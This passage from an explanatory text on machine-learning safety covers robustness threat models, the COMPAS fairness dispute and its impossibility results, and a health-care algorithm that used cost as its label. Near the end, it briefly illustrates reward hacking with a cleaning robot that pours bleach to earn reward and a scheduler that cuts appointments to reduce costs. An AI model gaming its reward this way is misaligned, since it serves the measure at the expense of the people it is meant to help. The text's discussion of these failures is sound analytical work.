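This calculation still assumes that attackers stay within the limit of 8/255, so it does not answer the main objection. A better answer is that anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against tiny changes will also fail against the spammer and the pirate if they choose to use them. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the model may still fail against larger changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant tiny changes as a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and hoped that solutions would carry over to realistic attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report that this had not happened by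 2018.

According to *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), researchers have since extended the guarantees of randomized smoothing to rotated and shifted pictures, changes to a limited number of inputs, and some forms of data poisoning. This answers part of the objection, but each guarantee still needs a precise description of what the attacker can change. Such a description is hard to write for a bag over a stop sign, or for instructions that a job applicant hides in a CV for a language model to read.

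### What a security claim asserts

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a proper claim about a defence: a classifier achieves 90 per cent accuracy when the attacker has full access to the network and may change each number in the image by at most 0.031. This claim is about the worst case under a threat model, so it covers every attack within those limits, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The 90 per cent is still an average over images, and it can hide a class of images, or a group of people, that the defence protects much less.

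Evidence for a claim that a classifier resists attacks within stated limits builds up slowly, since each failed attack rules out only one way of searching. A single attack that stays within those limits and lowers accuracy below the claimed level, say to 80 per cent, refutes the claim, however many others have failed. Painting over half the picture does not refute a claim that covers only tiny changes. The owner has to decide whether the limits, known as the threat model, describe the attackers the system will face.

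## The COMPAS risk score and conflicting definitions of fairness

Testing a classifier for fairness requires choosing which rate to compare between groups, just as testing its resistance to attack requires choosing a threat model. In 2016, ProPublica and the software company Northpointe compared different rates for the same criminal risk score, COMPAS, and reached opposite conclusions about its fairness. Researchers soon proved that a score like COMPAS could not pass both tests.

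COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to courts in many parts of the US. It estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The software combines answers to a questionnaire with facts from the defendant's criminal record and gives a score from 1 to 10. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

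### ProPublica's analysis and the company's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to later arrests by name and date of birth. This matching was wrong in about 4 per cent of the 400 cases checked. The analysis counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and missed court dates.

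To compare errors, they used two years of records on 7,214 people and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants and the rates calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
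| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score flagged. For Black defendants, it is 805 out of 1,795. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score did not flag. The *predictive value* is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, and the *base rate* is the share of the whole group who had one.

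ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

Northpointe looked at predictive value instead. About 60 per cent of the people COMPAS flagged were arrested again, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could interpret the score the same way for both groups. On this basis, *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, equivant, rejects the finding of racial bias outright. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel analysed the same data and found no evidence that the score's predictions were racially biased.

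In its reply, ProPublica accepted that the predictive values were similar but objected that they reflected the point of view of a judge, who sees a score and wants to know how likely a new crime is. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to classify them as dangerous, and in Broward County that depended heavily on race.

The argument was harder to settle because the formula was secret. Northpointe told ProPublica that the factors included education and employment, but would not disclose the calculation. The number of inputs was also in dispute. The questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most record a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

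The data also included too many people with a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that they made up 45.1 per cent of the file, when a consistent cut-off date would have given 36.2 per cent. This mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates but distorts the predictive values, so it affects the company's evidence more than the journalists'.

### Four criteria

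Both sides were using a *group fairness* criterion, a rule that some statistic must be the same for every protected group. Four of these criteria come up most often.

| Criterion | What must be equal | COMPAS (Black / white defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | 59% / 35% |
| Equal error rates | False positive rates | 45% / 23% |
| | False negative rates | 28% / 48% |
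| Predictive parity | The predictive value | 63% / 59% |
| Calibration | The chance of a new arrest at each score | Roughly equal |

A risk score can be calibrated, with each score level corresponding to the same reoffending rate in every group, and still fail predictive parity. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a medium score and 80 per cent of those with a high score reoffend in each of two groups. If the people flagged as medium or high risk in one group are split evenly between the two levels, the predictive value for that group is 70 per cent. If three-quarters of those flagged in the other group have medium scores, its predictive value is 65 per cent.

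*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts most such criteria into three families. *Independence*, which includes demographic parity, requires the score to be unrelated to group membership. *Separation* requires this only among people with the same outcome, which leads to equal error rates across groups. *Sufficiency*, which includes calibration and predictive parity, requires a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group.

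Demographic parity has few defenders in criminal justice. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that it would rule out even a perfect predictor if base rates differ. It would also allow a lender to choose carefully among applicants from one group and at random from another, as long as the lender accepted the same percentage of each. Demographic parity makes more sense for jobs or university places, where law or policy may call for proportionate numbers.

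### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the journalists' finding followed from the company's defence. The proof only requires counting people.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them reoffend and (1−*p*)*N* do not. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the predictive value. The score correctly flags *pN*(1−FNR) people. These make up a fraction PPV of everyone flagged, so for each of them there are (1−PPV)/PPV people whom the score flagged wrongly. The number of false positives is therefore

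*pN*(1−FNR) × (1−PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1−*p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p*/(1−*p*)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only *p*/(1−*p*) differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and a risk score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both. In the first group, the score flags 325 of the 500 people who reoffend. Those 325 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so the score also wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 43 per cent. In the second group, it flags 260 of the 400 people who reoffend and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 who do not, or 29 per cent.

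The gap in Broward County was wider, at 45 and 23 per cent, because COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders. The formula therefore shows that some imbalance was unavoidable once predictive values were equal, but a designer can shift it between false positives and false negatives. For example, Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white ones, while keeping predictive values equal, would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of the actual 28 per cent. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ.

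Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

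To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1−*p*)*y* = *p*. This rearranges to

(1−*p*)*y* = *p*(1−*x*).

If *x* is 0.6, then *y* must be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 50 per cent, but about 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 40 per cent. Both groups can have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means perfect prediction.

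Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In the COMPAS data, base rates were far from equal, and the predictions were wrong for about a third of the defendants. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, so a judge who estimated risk without a computer would face the same conflict.

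The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers on educational and employment tests proposed competing definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that these could not all hold at once. It also includes a proof that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ, unless the score is useless or perfect. Demographic parity and equal error rates, for example, conflict because the share of a group that is flagged is *p*(1−FNR) + (1−*p*)FPR, where *p* is the share that reoffends. If both error rates are equal across groups but *p* is not, the flagged shares can match only if the score flags reoffenders and everyone else at the same rate, which makes it no better than chance.

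Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each criterion compares an average between two groups, such as the average number of people flagged. If the groups' data differ in any way, some average outside the checklist will differ too, even when the groups match on every listed criterion and have the same base rates. But the theorem counts every difference between groups as a violation, including some that nobody would object to, such as a small difference in average age, so people still have to decide which differences matter.

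### Changing the data, the training or the cut-off

A designer who has chosen a fairness criterion can try to meet it by changing the training data, the training process, or the way scores are turned into decisions.

Changes to the data include giving some records more weight, as the bank did with its women customers, and transforming the inputs so that they no longer reveal a person's group. The second method is meant to make any model trained on the new inputs fair, but Matsui Smola and Smola prove that it cannot fully work when base rates differ. In that case, inputs that hide group membership both overall and among people with the same outcome contain no information about the outcome. Partial hiding is possible, and they calculate how much predictive information must be lost for each gain in fairness.

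To change the training, designers usually add a term to the objective function. One version is

average penalty + λ × (gap)²,

where the gap is the difference between the average scores of Black and white people with no new arrest. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. The larger λ is, the more accuracy the model will give up to close the gap. The formula uses average scores because the number of people above a cut-off changes in jumps, which leaves training without a useful gradient.

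The third approach leaves the model unchanged. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method for achieving equal error rates, which they call *equalized odds*, that needs only the finished score and a sample of people whose outcomes and groups are known.

1. For each group, try every cut-off and record the false positive rate and the *true positive rate*, which is the share of reoffenders flagged. Plotting one against the other gives a curve for each group.
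2. Add the points that a lottery can reach. Flagging people by one cut-off half the time and by another the other half gives rates halfway between the two.
3. Find the pairs of rates that both groups can reach. These lie under both curves.
4. Put a price on each kind of error and choose the pair with the lowest total cost. Then give each group the cut-off or lottery that produces it.

ProPublica's counts have only one cut-off, between low and medium risk, so the calculation is short. COMPAS has a false positive rate of 44.8 per cent and a true positive rate of 72.0 per cent for Black defendants, and 23.5 and 52.3 per cent for white defendants. Apart from flagging everyone or no one, the only option that could have the lowest expected loss is a false positive rate of 38.3 per cent and a true positive rate of 61.6 per cent for both groups. To reach these rates, the court would randomly ignore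 about 15 per cent of the flags on Black defendants and randomly flag about 19 per cent of the white defendants with low scores.

The error rates are now equal, but 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants go on to have a new arrest, compared with only 51 per cent of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova's formula predicts this conflict. The court would also be flagging about 220 more white defendants who never had a new arrest, solely to make the error rates match. With all ten score levels, the method could rely more on different cut-offs and less on lotteries, but some people would still be worse off.

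Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which equalises only one of the two error rates and never requires a lottery. In lending, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

Equalising rates over a whole population still allows unequal results in a short run of decisions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) addresses this with "fairness shields", programs that monitor decisions as they are made and override some of them. A shield guarantees that the gap between groups is within a set limit at the end of a fixed period, while interfering as little as possible.

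### Similar people, similar scores

After the lottery, a white defendant with a low score has a 19 per cent chance of being flagged, while a Black defendant with the same score has none. Group criteria permit this because they constrain only group rates. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead proposed a criterion for individuals, under which similar people should get similar treatment.

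They assume a measure *d*(*x*, *y*) of how different two people *x* and *y* are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1. The model *M* gives each person a probability for each possible decision. It is fair if, for every pair of people,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. When there are only two possible decisions, *D* is the difference between the two people's chances. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, for instance, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The bank can pursue any goal it likes within this limit.

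Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, and robustness to adversarial examples requires much the same thing. The smoothed image classifiers of the previous section satisfy a version of the formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of length *L* to a picture can alter a label's share of the votes by at most about 0.4*L*/σ. The fairness and robustness requirements both apply to every pair of inputs, so meeting them on average is not enough.

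Security and fairness research measure distance differently. Security researchers base it on what an attacker can change, so two pictures are close if their pixels are close, while fairness researchers base it on what ought to matter. For example, two applicants from opposite ends of a city may be identical for the purpose of a loan, even though their postcodes are very different.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying this measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose one, which should be public and open to revision. An obvious candidate treats people as identical if their records match in everything except the protected trait. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as too permissive, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

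Ignoring a protected trait can also be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A measure of similarity that leaves out sex would therefore overstate women's risk, which is why Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

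### Rearrests and the spread of risk

All the figures so far use new arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended without getting caught. This would not bias the comparison much if everyone were equally likely to be caught, but Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor drug offences.

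Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. The rearrest rates are then 32 and 24 per cent. A score that predicts rearrest accurately will rate the first group as riskier and pass a calibration test, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The false positive rates are unreliable too, because they count people who reoffended but escaped arrest as not having reoffended.

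Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this objection and see no easy solution, because arrests and convictions are usually all that anyone can observe. They recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted. This reduces the problem, but it leaves out other crimes a court may care about, such as burglary. The health-care algorithm in the next section had a similar fault, but the hospitals had better data available.

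They object mainly to equal error rates as a goal. They argue that a fair system should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

Two groups with the same base rate of reoffending can have different false positive rates, even when the risk estimates are correct and the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and a base rate of 40 per cent, and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent. In the first group, half the people have a 20 per cent risk of reoffending and half have a 60 per cent risk. The court detains the 500 higher-risk people, 200 of whom would not have reoffended. The group has 600 people in total who would not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 33 per cent. In the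 second group, everyone has a 40 per cent risk, so the court detains nobody and the false positive rate is zero.

A group's false positive rate can also fall without any benefit to its members. If police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 low-risk Black people for minor drug offences, and the court had released them all and none had reoffended, the rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45 to 29 per cent, even though the same 805 people would still have been wrongly flagged.

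Hardt and colleagues had argued that requiring equal error rates gives designers a reason to collect better data on the group that the model serves worst. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that the requirement can instead encourage designers to make predictions worse for one group. They built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward data. It ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 75 per cent for white ones, so there was no lack of information about Black defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate, which reduced the 76 per cent to 57, compared with 50 for guessing.

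Separate cut-offs also cause harm. If the best cut-off for everyone were a 25 per cent risk of violent crime, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to use 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (Corbett-Davies and Goel give these figures for the opposite groups, but that would widen the gap and contradict their explanation.) The court would then detain white defendants with risks between 17 and 25 per cent, whom it would otherwise release. It would also release Black defendants with risks between 25 and 31 per cent, whose victims would mostly come from their own communities.

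These arguments are convincing reasons not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but they don't show that the gap is harmless. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone who is flagged the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference in their false positive rates times the range of penalties. With ProPublica's rates and a range of 12 months, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior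 offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Using the same cut-off for everyone is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it, and calibration is a weak check on those estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores people by postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn down creditworthy Black applicants in poor districts by ignoring their income and credit history.

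### Choosing a criterion

Since no score can satisfy every fairness criterion, someone has to choose among them. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) observes that this choice is often left to the algorithm's designer. This is a poor arrangement when the people affected want different things. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses COMPAS to show how much their priorities can differ. Public safety advocates want the system to treat people with similar records alike and to identify those who will reoffend. Others want equal outcomes across groups regardless of base rates. People who run rehabilitation programmes want reoffenders from every group to have an equal chance of a place. In that case, being flagged as high risk brings help, so a false negative is the error that harms the defendant.

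Public opinion does not settle which definition of fairness to use. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave 85 people descriptions of a cancer-detection system for two racial groups. Participants preferred a joint system that was equally accurate for both groups when separate models for each group were equally accurate, or when they had no information about the separate models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the joint system to keep the difference. Their judgments depended on what they thought had caused the gap. The researchers recruited mainly through a university engineering department, student residences and data science groups, so the results may be weak evidence of what patients or defendants think.

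Hardt and colleagues had already proved that statistics alone cannot reveal the cause. They constructed one case in which the best score for predicting loan repayment uses a person's group directly, and another in which it uses only income, which differs between groups. Most people would judge the two cases differently. But the scores, outcomes and groups have the same statistical pattern in both, so no test based only on them can distinguish the cases.

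Equality is not the only possible aim, and *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) lists alternatives from political philosophy, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible, giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups' interests, or bringing every group up to a minimum. Any of these could count against the lottery that flags low-risk white defendants, because the lottery harms those defendants without helping anyone worse off. Cancelling some of the flags on Black defendants would be easier to defend.

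Even people who agree on a criterion can disagree about the size of a violation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that it matters whether one subtracts two rates or divides them. False positive rates of 45 and 23 per cent differ by 22 percentage points and have a ratio of about 2. Rates of 2 and 1 per cent have nearly the same ratio but differ by only one point. A regulator choosing which systems to investigate could therefore choose differently depending on which measure it used.

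### What a fairness claim compares

A precise claim about COMPAS needs a population, two groups, an outcome, a cut-off and a rate, because changing any of them can change the result. Among defendants in ProPublica's sample who had no new arrest within two years, 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people had a medium or high score, so Black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have a false positive. When ProPublica counted only high scores as a flag, they were three times as likely.

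A single attack can refute a security claim, but one defendant's case, however badly the score misjudged them, cannot refute a claim about rates across thousands of people. Critics can show that the counts are wrong, as they partly were here, or argue, as Northpointe did, that the comparison is the wrong one. Northpointe did not need to deny that the false positive rates were 45 and 23 per cent, and ProPublica did not deny that predictive values were similar. They disagreed about which comparison should matter to a court, and more data on the same defendants would not have resolved that.

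## The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A score can be calibrated for one outcome and badly biased for another. COMPAS predicted new arrests, which are a doubtful measure of crime. Software that hospitals in the United States used to choose patients for extra care had a similar problem. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that its scores predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

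The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments with their primary care doctor. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Researchers usually have to test commercial software from the outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and objective, and records of the patients' health and costs in the following year.

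### Same score, different health

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. The software scored every patient once a year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If *R* is the score and *H* is a measure of health in the following year, an unbiased score should satisfy

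average *H* among Black patients with score *R* = average *H* among white patients with score *R*.

This is the calibration test from the COMPAS dispute, applied to health outcomes. The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

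A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at blood tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in the death rate.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap to estimate how many places it affected. They replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

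Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions on average than white patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. A test for demographic parity would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the records and 17.7 per cent of the patients selected, which might suggest that the software favoured them.

### How an accurate prediction misranks patients

The algorithm's *label*, the outcome it learned to predict, was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race.

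The score was well calibrated as a prediction of spending. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

But spending depends on how much care people get as well as how much they need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but cost more in emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care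 than those assigned to a white doctor.

Suppose two patients are equally ill and full treatment for either would cost $10,000 a year. The first gets all of it. The second lives far from the clinic, gets 20 per cent less care, and so costs $8,000. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, a model that predicts costs perfectly will select the first patient and reject the second. The second patient would have to need $11,250 of care to be selected, because 80 per cent of that is $9,000, while a patient with full access to care would have to need only $9,000.

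Let *N* be the care a person needs, in dollars, and *a* the fraction they receive, so their cost is *aN*. If *a* is 1 in one group and 0.8 in another, people with the same predicted cost *R* need *R* dollars of care in the first group and *R*/0.8 = 1.25*R* in the second. The score is perfectly calibrated for cost, but at every level it understates the second group's needs.

Leaving out race does not prevent this, because the model can predict another low bill from the second patient's low bills last year. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

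Developers had ordinary reasons to choose cost as the label. Insurers record it for everyone, sicker people cost more on average, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed above the 97th percentile.

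| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. It also found more of the illness, though less of the spending.

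Even so, 26.7 per cent is far below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, which swapped patients according to their actual health. A real model has to predict their health in advance and will make mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly attributes the 46.5 per cent figure to a change of label.

The researchers also took their results to the software's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

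Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could in principle have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9 per cent.

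### An accident without an exploit

The software fits the 2016 agenda's category of accidents that come from a wrong objective function. Its task was to find people with complex health needs, but its formal objective was to predict their costs. Perfect learning would not have prevented the harm, since the model that rejected the second patient in the example made no errors. More records would only have made its prediction of the $8,000 bill more precise. The harm did not require an attacker either, because the bills were genuine and nobody had tampered with the software.

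Amodei and colleagues also describe an accident's results as "unexpected", which fits this case less well. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the manufacturer could have foreseen the problem even if it did not intend it. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, treats whether a design choice produces bias as a separate question from whether to blame someone for it or call it accidental. On that view, the health-care algorithm was discriminatory whether or not its designers were careless.

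The case also resembles the agenda's problem of scalable oversight, since a full medical assessment of every patient would have been expensive. But the hospital's records already contained the diagnoses needed to count chronic conditions, so expense only partly explains why the algorithm predicted cost instead of need.

Reward hacking works differently, because the proxy can be reasonable until the system starts to maximise it. Amodei and colleagues imagine that their cleaning robot's success at cleaning is normally proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. This illustrates *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

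In the hospital, cost was already a worse proxy for the needs of Black patients before anyone trained a model on it. The model learned this pattern from the records. It could not change anyone's bills and did not exploit a loophole in its objective. Some of the defences that the 2016 agenda proposes against reward hacking would therefore have detected nothing, including the "trip wire", a weakness that designers plant on purpose so that they can catch a system exploiting it. The case would be closer to reward hacking if the system were rewarded for reducing costs and could schedule appointments, because it could then raise its reward by offering fewer of them.

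Amodei and colleagues do list one remedy that applies here, which is to combine several proxies for the same goal, since a combination may be harder to game and more robust. The manufacturer's new label, which mixed health with cost, did something similar. Amodei and colleagues also warn that some failures may affect all the proxies at once. This is a danger in health care, because someone who rarely sees a doctor will have lower bills and fewer recorded diagnoses.

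### Who decides what to predict

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". On this view, the designers made a specification error and can correct it by choosing a label that better represents the programme's purpose, without special fairness constraints on the training. The 84 per cent reduction is strong evidence that this can work.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tried to automate part of the search for a label. They call it "performance-invariant bias" when a model predicts its label equally well for two groups but the people it selects from each are different. Their method, AEquity, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records. It estimates how many records the network would need to learn each group, based on how the network's errors fall as it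 trains on more records. A large difference between groups suggests that the label means different things for them.

They tested AEquity on 1,024 records from the cost-prediction problem. When total cost was the label, the difference between high-risk Black and white patients was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The method thus selected the same label as the 2019 study, using only 3 per cent of the data. But it can only choose among the labels it is given, and it selects the one for which the two groups look most alike, which is not necessarily the best measure of need.

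Better labels can have the same fault as cost. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis, and describes some measurement bias as inevitable. Suppose both patients in the earlier example have four chronic conditions, but one of the second patient's is undiagnosed. A model that perfectly predicts recorded conditions will still rank that patient lower.

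*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, therefore requires auditors to compare scores with a separate measure of need. This measure must not depend on the training label, must make sense to a clinician, and must come from outside the data used to build the model. If no available measure meets these conditions, auditors can raise concerns about the model but cannot fail it. The result may also change with the measure they choose, which *RISED* treats as a reason to get better data.

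*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity. It proposes checking first whether a model predicts what its designers meant it to predict. If it does not, the designers need to reconsider how they formulated the problem, even if the model passes the fairness tests.

Other researchers doubt that choosing a label is a technical question. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) traces the bias to the choice between reducing costs and increasing access to care. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) classifies such proxies under "value misalignment" and gives an example from Britain, where formulas for estimating kidney function included a correction for ethnicity. The correction could change the estimates for Black patients, and therefore their eligibility for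 specialist care or a transplant. People had written the correction into the formulas, so it could not be blamed on a lack of data.

Obermeyer and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument. They say that any of their three labels could be justified as a measure of who is likely to benefit, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent depending on the label. Total cost suits an insurer that wants to find its most expensive patients, avoidable cost suits a programme meant to prevent emergencies, and the number of chronic conditions suits one meant to help the sickest people. Even that last label requires a judgement about what counts as sick, because a simple count gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

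None of these labels directly measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, but some of these patients may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference. Estimating the benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme. Someone would still have to decide whether avoiding a hospital stay for one patient matters more than better controlling another's diabetes.

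The 2019 software contained a specification error, because its stated goal was to identify complex health needs and cost was a poor measure of them. If the stated goal had been to find the most expensive patients, the same predictions would have been correct, and critics could only have objected to the goal. The manufacturer's combined label also depends on a choice of goal, because someone had to decide how much weight to give to health and how much to cost. Experiments can show which patients gain or lose a place under each weighting, but choosing a weighting means deciding whose needs come first.

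### Practice and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Some health systems still select patients by predicted cost. UCLA Health has used predicted cost since December 2024 to choose Medicare Advantage members for its care management programme, according to its *Evaluation of MA Proactive Care Program Using Cost Prediction Model*. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people on the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Other patients enter the same care management programme through a different model. *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team*, published by UC Tech News, describes that model as predicting preventable hospital admissions and emergency visits.

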